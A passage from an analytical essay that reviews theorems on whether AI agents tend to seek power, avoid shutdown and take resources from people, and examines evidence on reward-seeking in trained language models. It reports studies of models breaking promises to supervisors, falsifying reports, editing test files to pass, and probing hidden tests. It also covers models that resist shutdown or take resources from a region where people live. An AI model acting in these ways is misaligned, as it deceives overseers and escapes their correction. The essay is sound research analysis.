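Thorstad also asks why anyone should care what an agent would do if its values were rearranged. In Thorstad's example, an agent gives Off a value of 3, Den and Stairs 2 each, North and South 1 each, and the other three states 0. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it heads for North or South, and if we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, it goes to Den and Stairs.

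We can work out the whole orbit for a patient agent. In about 19% of the rearrangements, off is the single best place to end up, and in another 9% it ties for best. In the remaining 72%, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. These percentages don't affect what Thorstad's agent does, because an agent acts on the values it has.

Thorstad thinks the count is most naturally read as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent whose values favour shutdown was lucky, because slightly different design or training could easily have given it any of the other arrangements. We should therefore expect many agents like it to have values that don't favour shutdown. Thorstad points out that the model can't support this claim, because it includes no training and no account of how agents get their values.

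Thorstad compares the agent to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a person who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. Some people may be like that, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been one of them. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values favour a crime, up from one of the two original arrangements, but the extra options barely raise the chance that an ordinary person will commit a crime.

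I think this succeeds as an objection to relying on the count alone. Thorstad also argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The example of the old lady does not establish that. We can be confident that most people won't rob her because we have a lot of experience of how people turn out. To be confident about an AI system, we would need evidence about how training shapes its values.

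### Rare rewards can be easy to specify

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier working paper, makes a related complaint about what it calls designer neutrality, meaning that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. But we want to know what will happen given the choices that designers are likely to make. If the theorems show only what happens when designers use no judgement, the lesson is that designers should use judgement. Choosing a safe reward function may be difficult, but Thorstad says that this claim needs an argument.

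A critic of the theorems gave an example in an online discussion. An agent can stop or continue at each step, for up to a million steps. There are a million possible reward functions, one for each step, and each rewards the agent only for stopping at its step. Only one of them rewards stopping at step 436. When the agent reaches that step, 999,564 of the reward functions make it optimal to continue.

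A developer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can nevertheless choose that reward function and train on it, regardless of the other 999,999. The same critic noted that adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases the number of states the room can be in, but nobody would expect an agent to prefer the room for that reason. Training from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward, is also meant to concentrate probability on a small group of reward functions that people like.

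The example shows that the share of reward functions with some property is a very poor guide to how hard it is to choose one that has it. It does not show that safe rewards are easy to specify in general. "Stop at step 436" is a short instruction that a program can check exactly, but "Help people, and let them switch you off when they want to" is much harder to turn into a number.

### Gallow's model of random desires

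One way to avoid the problems with counting is to put a probability distribution on an agent's goals from the start. Gallow does this in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) for an imagined superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that such a system would have desires and that careless design would amount to picking them at random. These assumptions favor Bostrom, who holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Gallow notes that training an agent for a task might instead make the agent more likely to want to do it.

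The model has a finite set of worlds, meaning complete ways that things could turn out. A function D gives each world W a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if our probabilities for these numbers meet three main conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- For each world, a value more than any given amount above μ is as likely as a value more than that amount below it.
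- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

A technical condition also ensures that exact ties have probability zero in the cases that matter. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which for an act A is

EU(A) = sum over all worlds W of P_A(W) × D(W)

where P_A(W) is the probability the agent gives to world W on the supposition that it does A.

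The first result about probabilities is that, for any two acts, random desires are as likely to favour A over B as B over A. To see why, subtract one expected utility from the other:

EU(A) − EU(B) = sum over all worlds W of [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × [D(W) − μ]

Subtracting μ doesn't change the total, because the differences in probability add up to zero. Each term is symmetric around zero and independent of the others, so the sum is also symmetric around zero and is positive exactly as often as it is negative. If an agent must choose between staying on and shutting down, and has no later decisions to make, random desires give no reason to expect one choice over the other.

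With three or more acts, the probabilities can differ. Gallow assumes here that a description of a world includes what the agent did, so two acts never lead to the same world. This allows for an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and would rather not stop to kill humanity for resources. Each of n acts then has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. An act has a probability of 1/2 of being better than any given alternative, and if it is already better than some alternatives, the probability that it is also better than the next is at least 1/2. The minimum is therefore 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

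### The three biases

Gallow finds three ways in which random desires do make some choices more likely than others. The first is a preference for acts that leave less to chance. To derive it, Gallow adds the assumption that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of A then has mean μ and standard deviation

σ × √(sum over all worlds W of P_A(W)²)

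If A is certain to lead to one particular world, the standard deviation of its expected utility is σ. If A is equally likely to lead to any of 100 worlds, the standard deviation is only σ/10, because good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. An act with a larger standard deviation is more likely to be best and also more likely to be worst. In an extreme case with three acts, two are so uncertain that their expected utilities are always very close to μ. The third act, which has a certain outcome, is then best almost half the time, and the other two are each best about a quarter of the time.

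This bias has no obvious connection to power. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily predict what it will do after improving its own intelligence, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Keeping a new and disruptive agent running may also make the future less predictable than switching it off.

The second bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. It should take the first prize only if it likes that prize best. With five prizes and identically distributed desires, it waits on the first day with probability 4/5. The permutation count gives the same 1/n rule, but here the result is a probability because Gallow assumes a distribution over desires that treats the prizes alike.

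The result also shows where the two approaches agree. Random desires do not favour either of two acts when each has fixed consequences. But if one act lets the agent choose again, the comparison is between the best of several outcomes and a single outcome, and the best of several is usually better. This is also why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in the theorem of Turner and colleagues.

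But a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and the others begin with a round of roulette. If the agent picks a complete plan at the start and is equally likely to favour any of them, it will probably play roulette.

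The third bias is towards an agent keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent will choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it changes them, it gets a with new desires. Otherwise it keeps its old desires and gets whichever of a and b it now prefers to get with them. If the values of these three possible worlds are independent and identically distributed, there is a 2/3 probability that the better of the two worlds with old desires is better than the one with new desires. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all.

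Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth in it but is mostly false, and that the three biases do not by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome. Part of the reason is that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

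Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a somewhat similar view in a separate decision-theoretic analysis. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

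Gallow's third condition is very strong. Under it, even if we learn that an agent highly values a world with a million paperclips, we can't infer anything about how much it values a world with a million and one. Hardly any recognisable goal works like this. An agent that wants more of something has related values across a huge number of worlds, and resources might help it in nearly all of them. So Gallow shows that complete ignorance of an agent's goals supports only weak predictions. Gallow says it will take empirical work to find out whether the goals that AI systems actually acquire would converge more strongly.

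### Are harmless rewards hard to specify?

This brings us back to Turner and colleagues' one-sentence defence. There is certainly evidence that designers can fail to specify what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and got more reward when fewer dry tomatoes were visible. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's top. It stood the red block on end.

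Both reward functions matched the designer's intentions in many situations and went wrong in a particular way, so neither mistake resembles a random permutation. These examples show that a designer can choose the wrong reward function, but they don't support the idea that the result is equally likely to be any member of the orbit.

The number of alternatives to shutdown could still matter, depending on how the designer's mistakes are related. Suppose a designer wants Off to have the highest reward, but each of n other states has a small probability ε of getting a higher one by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, Off remains best with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 37% for a thousand states and less than 0.01% for ten thousand. In the second case the defence would be right, because a designer who is very reliable about each state would still almost certainly fail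 overall.

If the mistakes have a common cause, the number of states matters much less. A reward function built from a few features might get all ten thousand states right or get thousands of them wrong together. This is also why adding more possible crimes does not make Thorstad's pedestrian more dangerous. Whatever leads someone to reject robbery will usually lead them to reject blackmail and murder as well. Real reward functions and learned values probably have a lot of this shared structure, so I don't expect a calculation that assumes independent mistakes to be a good guide. But shared structure can also spread a single mistake across many states, so we can't assume that it makes agents safe.

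Thorstad also argues that specification is hardest when designers have to reduce a goal to a simple formula, and that language models can understand much more than the literal instruction. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model could recognise an unstated limit on its goal, but much weaker evidence about whether a system acting in the world would respect such a limit when doing so made its goal harder to achieve.

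## Does the result carry over to agents produced by training?

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal policies. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust a neural network, and the trained network may behave quite differently from the optimal policy for the reward function. Applying the theorem to a trained system requires showing that the system is close to optimal for some reward function, or proving a version that does not assume optimality.

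### What reward does during training

In policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the network assigns a probability to each action the agent could take. After the agent acts, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters. In the simplest version,

change in parameters = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in state s, and G is the total reward that followed. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely, and α is a small number that limits the size of the step. A large reward therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in similar situations. Reward appears only as a multiplier, and the formula does not give the network a desire for reward or even a representation of it. A deployed network usually receives no reward.

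In 2022 Turner concluded from this that trained agents will not, in general, aim at reward. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does and realise that it could press the button itself. But doing so would make the robot care about pressing buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in bins. A robot that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

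Textbook convergence theorems prove that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy, but Turner argues that an agent meeting their conditions would have to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Training that selects for reward also may not produce agents that want reward, contrary to a common argument. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

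Turner's argument undermines the inference that training will produce a certain policy because that policy would earn the most reward. It doesn't rule out power-seeking, and the robot even has an instrumental reason to protect its goal from the button.

Turner's later judgement of the 2021 paper follows from this. Turner completed a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning while still believing that agents aim at reward, and later came to regard any reasoning from that premise as suspect until something else supports it. The 2021 proofs remain valid, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli concede at the start of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

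The original theorem could still be useful if its reward function represented the goal an agent has learned rather than the signal that trained it. The agent would then need to have such a goal and pursue it well, and the count would have to cover the goals training might produce.

### Do language models aim at what their grader rewards?

Turner's rubbish robot starts training with no concept of reward, but a language model begins reinforcement learning after reading a vast amount of text, some of it about how people train AI systems. It can therefore reason about reward from the start, and training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 having missed this in 2022, and now treats whether it happens as an empirical question.

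It is hard to answer by watching a model work. A model that tries to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, does the same thing as a model that tries to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure of reward-seeking is

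(rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate of the same style when users prefer it and the grader does not)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the user's. The test makes these preferences conflict because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing. The researchers described the preferences in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might treat a stated preference as a test. They also tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

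They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, changed much less. An improved ability to absorb documents should have affected every conflict, so it is less likely to explain the shift toward the grader.

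In another test, on honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
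|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so it did not need to learn that its grader tolerated lying in order to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done at any cost. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

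Training that rewards cheating strengthens the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

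These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim, that training would hardly ever produce a model that puts reward ahead of the task its developers intended. They are weaker evidence about models in general. The o3 result comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the invented documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that this makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

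The o3 result does little to show whether the power-seeking theorem applies to trained models. A model can aim for its grader's approval and still fall far short of an optimal policy. And if it does have that aim, its goal is no longer a draw from a large set of reward functions. Whether it would accept shutdown depends on what it predicts the grader will reward in that situation. It might shut down in every test but have no incentive to once nobody is grading it, or it might try to take control of the grading.

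### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewards

Turner's point about selection has an exact form in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Leaving aside changes that happen during copying, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and 50 pass their tests and get a reward of 1. The tests don't check comments, but 30 of the passing programs and 10 of the failing ones have long comments, so 40% have them overall. If the next batch copies only programs that passed, 60% will have long comments. The equation gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives a rise of 0.2.

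*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but the actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait, training could not change its frequency, whatever the correlation. This fits Turner's original argument, since training can't reinforce thoughts about reward in an agent that never has them. It also shows why pretraining matters so much, since it supplies traits that post-training can then reinforce.

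Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

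If training includes ten equally common kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind is reinforced in a tenth of the training, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it, can be reinforced in all ten. *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a toy model, where enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start.

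But wanting to do what the user intended also works on every kind of task, as long as the graders reward what users intend. Varied training tasks therefore favour both this motivation and reward-seeking over narrow tricks, and they separate the two only where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that do as well as possible in training. It adds that such motivations are far from certain to arise, partly because developers have ways to help well-intentioned models score nearly as highly. The power-seeking theorems lack an account of the goals that training tends to produce. Theories of training dynamics may eventually supply one, but so far they predict which way a trait will move more clearly than what a finished model will want.

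### Choosing without maximising

Turner and Tadepalli repaired the theorem differently, by dropping its assumption that the agent is optimal. They treat an agent as a rule that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability of each outcome. For example, θ could be the reward function given to a training algorithm. The rule then covers both training the agent and letting it act. Here, f(A | θ) denotes the probability that the outcome falls in the set A.

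The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ of the parameter redirects it. That is, for every θ with f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), the permuted parameter gives f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ). It is retargetable in n ways if there are n permutations that meet these conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- The permuted parameter is still one that the rule allows.
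- Different permutations never produce the same permuted parameter.

The theorem then says that in every orbit

(number of parameters favouring B) ≥ n × (number of parameters favouring A)

The proof works by counting parameters. Each one that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two of them share a partner. So, excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in every orbit favour B.

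The paper's simplified version of Pac-Man shows how little this requires of an agent. The player can be killed by a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The paper works through an agent that maximises utility and one that chooses at random. Two other rules fall in between. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 5. A noisy chooser takes its favourite 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The table shows each agent's chance of dying.

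| Rule | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Satisficer | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Noisy chooser | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Death has each possible utility in two of the six assignments. The maximiser and the noisy chooser are both more likely to die than survive in two assignments, and more likely to survive in the other four. In the two where death is more likely, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival more likely, so both agents are retargetable in two ways. The satisficer is equally likely to die or survive in four assignments and certain to survive in two. Because it is never more likely to die than survive, it meets the definition without being redirected. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing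 the utilities does not change its choice.

The averages are equal because each rule depends only on the utilities, not on which outcome is which. Any such rule must give the three outcomes the same average chance when each outcome is assigned every utility equally often. With n outcomes, one of which is death, the average chance of death is 1/n whether the agent chooses intelligently or at random. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes and the symmetry of the rule.

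This answers the objection that trained agents are not optimal, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. The random agent usually survives, but it does nothing to protect itself and would not react if someone moved the fruit out of reach. People worry about agents that overcome obstacles to stay on. That requires competence, and the theorem does not assume that agents are competent or prove anything about their competence. The count also still gives every member of an orbit equal weight.

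### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects items. AI systems played it poorly for years because rewards are so rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether various training methods and decision procedures would lead an agent to leave the first room. They reason about the game rather than train agents to play it.

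The easiest case is an agent that goes to the highest-reward screen it can reach by step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can carry more combinations of items and has more places to stand. If there are n times as many outside, the agent is retargetable in n ways, and it leaves the room under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in each orbit, again leaving out ties.

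Nobody can run such a search in a large game, so the paper turns to a learning algorithm whose reward is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds at the end. Suppose that every item has a different positive weight and that the algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room with its key, the key must have a larger weight than the sword. If those two weights are swapped, training should produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. The paper also lists ending with both items as a possibility, and an algorithm that found this outcome would produce an agent that leaves under any positive weights.

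The argument fails for a weak algorithm. DQN, an influential system from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the weights could send it to another one. Go-Explore, a 2021 system designed to remember and return to promising places, explores well enough to be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this contrast that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. Part of what makes an algorithm useful, after all, is that people can train it to do many different things.

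The prediction depends on what changing the parameter redirects. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and dies unless it starts by climbing down the ladder. If changing the parameter redirects the agent among first actions, most parameters lead it to choose one of the other four, and it usually dies. If changing the parameter redirects it among final outcomes, most parameters lead it to climb down, because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond the ladder. The same theorem supports both predictions, so a forecast about a real system needs evidence that changing its reward changes the distant outcomes it brings about, not just its immediate habits.

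The paper proves the theorem and proves that several specific decision rules are retargetable. These include any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and an algorithm that learns by trial and error which first action yields the most reward. The paper labels the extension to large-scale training as speculation. It supposes that a highly capable trained agent will pursue goals represented inside its network, and that different reward functions would produce different goals. If so, most settings of the reward function would train agents that tend to seek power. The paper lists cases where this would not apply or would be no cause for concern, including an agent that shares human interests and a training process that cannot be retargeted.

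Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that agents were not yet dangerous because they could not learn complicated enough plans. That explanation is now much weaker. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Such competence makes retargetability over outcomes more plausible, but it does not show which outcomes training has aimed a model at.

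### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what a trained agent might do in a situation it has never encountered. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. They call a reward function training-compatible if the agent's behavior in every state it visited during training is optimal for that function.

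In the game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though all the feedback in training was correct.

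Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. From there, the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training, and the shutdown state never appeared in training either. Rewards are zero or positive. Unlike in Turner and colleagues' set-up, shutting down gives its reward only once, whereas an agent that stays on can keep returning to a rewarding state. Krakovna and Kramar call a state recurrent if some policy is certain to keep returning to it.

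Let r(Off) be the reward for shutting down and r(X) the reward for a recurrent state X that the agent can reach. Let V be the expected number of visits to X under a policy that goes there and keeps returning, with later visits discounted by γ as usual. For a room that the agent can enter at the next step and never leave, V = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal. Then γr(Off) ≥ γr(X)V, because going to X cannot earn more. If V is greater than 1, it follows that r(Off) > r(X), setting aside the case where both are zero.
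2. Exchange the two rewards. Going to X now earns at least γr(Off)V, and shutting down earns only γr(X). The first amount is larger, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. Neither state appeared in training, so the exchange does not alter any reward that the agent received there. The new function is training-compatible too.

The last step also requires that the agent cannot reach the new states during training. Otherwise, a large reward in one of them could make the agent's old behaviour suboptimal, and the new reward function would no longer fit that behaviour. Separate test levels in a game meet this condition.

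If n recurrent states have V greater than 1, there are n such exchanges, and each gives a different result because it puts the high reward in a different place. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that, excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible functions in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

Suppose the robot can shut down or go straight to one of three rooms and stay there. The rewards for these four options are 100, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and γ = 0.9. In 6 of the 24 possible assignments, Off has the reward of 100. Shutting down then earns 0.9 × 100 = 90, while going to the best room earns 0.9 × 3 × 10 = 27, so the robot shuts down. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the reward of 100 and going there earns 900, so the robot stays on. The robot therefore stays on in three-quarters of the assignments, which is exactly what the theorem guarantees when n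 = 3. The guarantee would rise to 90% with nine rooms and 99% with 99 rooms.

The share of assignments in which the robot avoids shutdown can be much higher than the guarantee. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 assignments. Even when Off has the 4, shutting down is worth 3.6 and the best room is worth 27, because the robot receives the shutdown reward only once. At γ = 0.9, that reward has to be more than ten times the best room's before shutdown is worthwhile, and at γ = 0.99 more than a hundred times. If the robot received Off's reward at every step, as it does in Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown would be best in 6 of the 24 assignments for either set of rewards. It is reasonable to assume that a machine collects nothing after it is off, but that assumption reduces the number of assignments in which shutdown is best.

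Patience also determines how many states count. At γ = 0.5, a room at the next step has V = 2, but a room one step further away has V = 1 and does not count. When γ is close enough to 1, every reachable recurrent state counts.

### Which goals do learners prefer?

To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to give the agent any training-compatible goal. They list this among their simplifying assumptions. Thorstad objects that learners do not treat all training-compatible goals as equally likely, and the practice of machine learning supports this.

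A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 100 new photographs in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, all compatible with its correct answers in training. Fewer than one in a quadrillion of these labellings gets 90 or more right. If learning picked among them at random, image classifiers would almost never work well on new photographs. Good classifiers do, because training strongly favours rules that carry patterns over from old cases to new ones.

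CoinRun doesn't fit the assumption well. An agent with random rewards in the new levels would head for some arbitrary spot, such as a ledge halfway along. The CoinRun agent ran to the end, as it had in training. It had learned the wrong goal, but the goal was simple and familiar, and someone who had thought about the training levels might have guessed it in advance.

There is also direct evidence that good behaviour can carry over. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education. They rewarded traits including truthfulness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. There would be no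 reason to expect this if a model's goals in new situations were drawn at random from all those compatible with its training, so n/(n + 1) is not the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown.

The best defence of Krakovna and Kramar's argument drops the assumption that the learned goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training, and relies instead on cases of misgeneralisation. Training favours some of these goals over others, but not necessarily the ones we want. A classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because the hospital helped predict pneumonia in the training data. Højmark and colleagues found a model that would keep a promise when it believed its grader rewarded honesty and usually broke it otherwise. In each case the system had learned a simple rule that worked well in training but that its designers did not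 want.

In CoinRun, the two obvious goals are reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and an agent that shuts down halfway through achieves neither. Both goals therefore give it a reason to stay on, which we can see without counting random reward functions. Omohundro's chess robot has the same reason. If most of the simple goals that fit an agent's training also give it a reason to stay on, Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion may well be right even though their assumption about probabilities is wrong.

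Other simple goals also fit the training data, such as finishing the level unless somebody says stop. If nobody says stop during training, an agent with this goal behaves the same way there as one that would ignore the instruction. Developers can change that by including shutdown requests in training. The theorem then no longer applies as stated, because it assumes that the agent has never encountered the shutdown state. This training would rule out goals that lead the agent to resist shutdown in the situations the training covers, but not the goal of shutting down whenever the grader seems to want it, which would earn just as much reward.

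## Do the theorems show that agents would take control from people?

POWER is an average of how well an agent can do across many reward functions, in an environment with no other decision-maker. Any people in that environment are just part of how one state leads to the next, so an agent can gain POWER without anybody else losing anything. People who worry about an AI takeover fear losing control or losing what they need to live, and POWER doesn't measure either loss. As Thorstad points out, the theorems are compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

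Turner and colleagues connect their results to human control only in the discussion at the end of the paper. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They offer no proof, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. They also cite earlier work on games between an agent and a human player, in which agents that minimised the human's ability to affect the game behaved as adversaries and agents that maximised it were helpful. Both objectives included the human's influence, so the games don't show how an agent with some other goal would treat people.

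### Taking resources from a region

The earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares includes resources explicitly. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region of its universe. Some actions use up resources, such as energy or technology, and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, because the agent can spend in one region what it took from another.

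A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is the paper's example. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start with. The paper proves three theorems:

- **Theorem 1:** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and it can afford a cheap lunch there alongside an optimal plan. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
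- **Theorem 2:** Suppose those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- **Theorem 3:** The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ, the biggest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

The proof of Theorem 3 starts with any plan that takes nothing from the region. By switching to the cheap lunch, the agent loses at most Δ inside the region and gains more than Δ outside, so the original plan was not optimal.

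However, taking resources could mean a single small withdrawal. The theorems don't imply that the agent strips the region of its resources or that anyone there comes to harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on a toy example called the Bit Universe to argue for those outcomes.

### An example with two regions

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, and each region has a weight that sets how much a 1 there counts.

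Suppose people live in region h, which starts as 1010, and they want it to stay that way. Region g starts as 0000. A 1 in g is worth 1 to the agent, a 1 in h is worth w, and the agent has no energy at first. Its best plan depends on w:

| Weight of the people's region | Final state of h | Final state of g | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| w below 1/2 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| w between 1/2 and 1 | 1X1X | 111X | 3 + 2w |
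| w above 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4w |

If the agent left h at 1010, it would have to burn two bits of g to flip the other two, for a total of 2 + 2w. It can always get one more by burning the two 0s in h and one bit of g, so it interferes with the people's region whatever the weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion for the Bit Universe in general. An agent that is indifferent to h burns nearly all of it for energy, as long as there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere. If the agent cares about h, it leaves at most one 0 there.

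Thorstad objects that the weight comes from outside the model, presumably from designers, who could make it large. The agent would then move resources into the people's region. But a large weight isn't enough. In the table, people who wanted 1010 get 1111 even with w = 100, because the agent has the wrong goal for their region.

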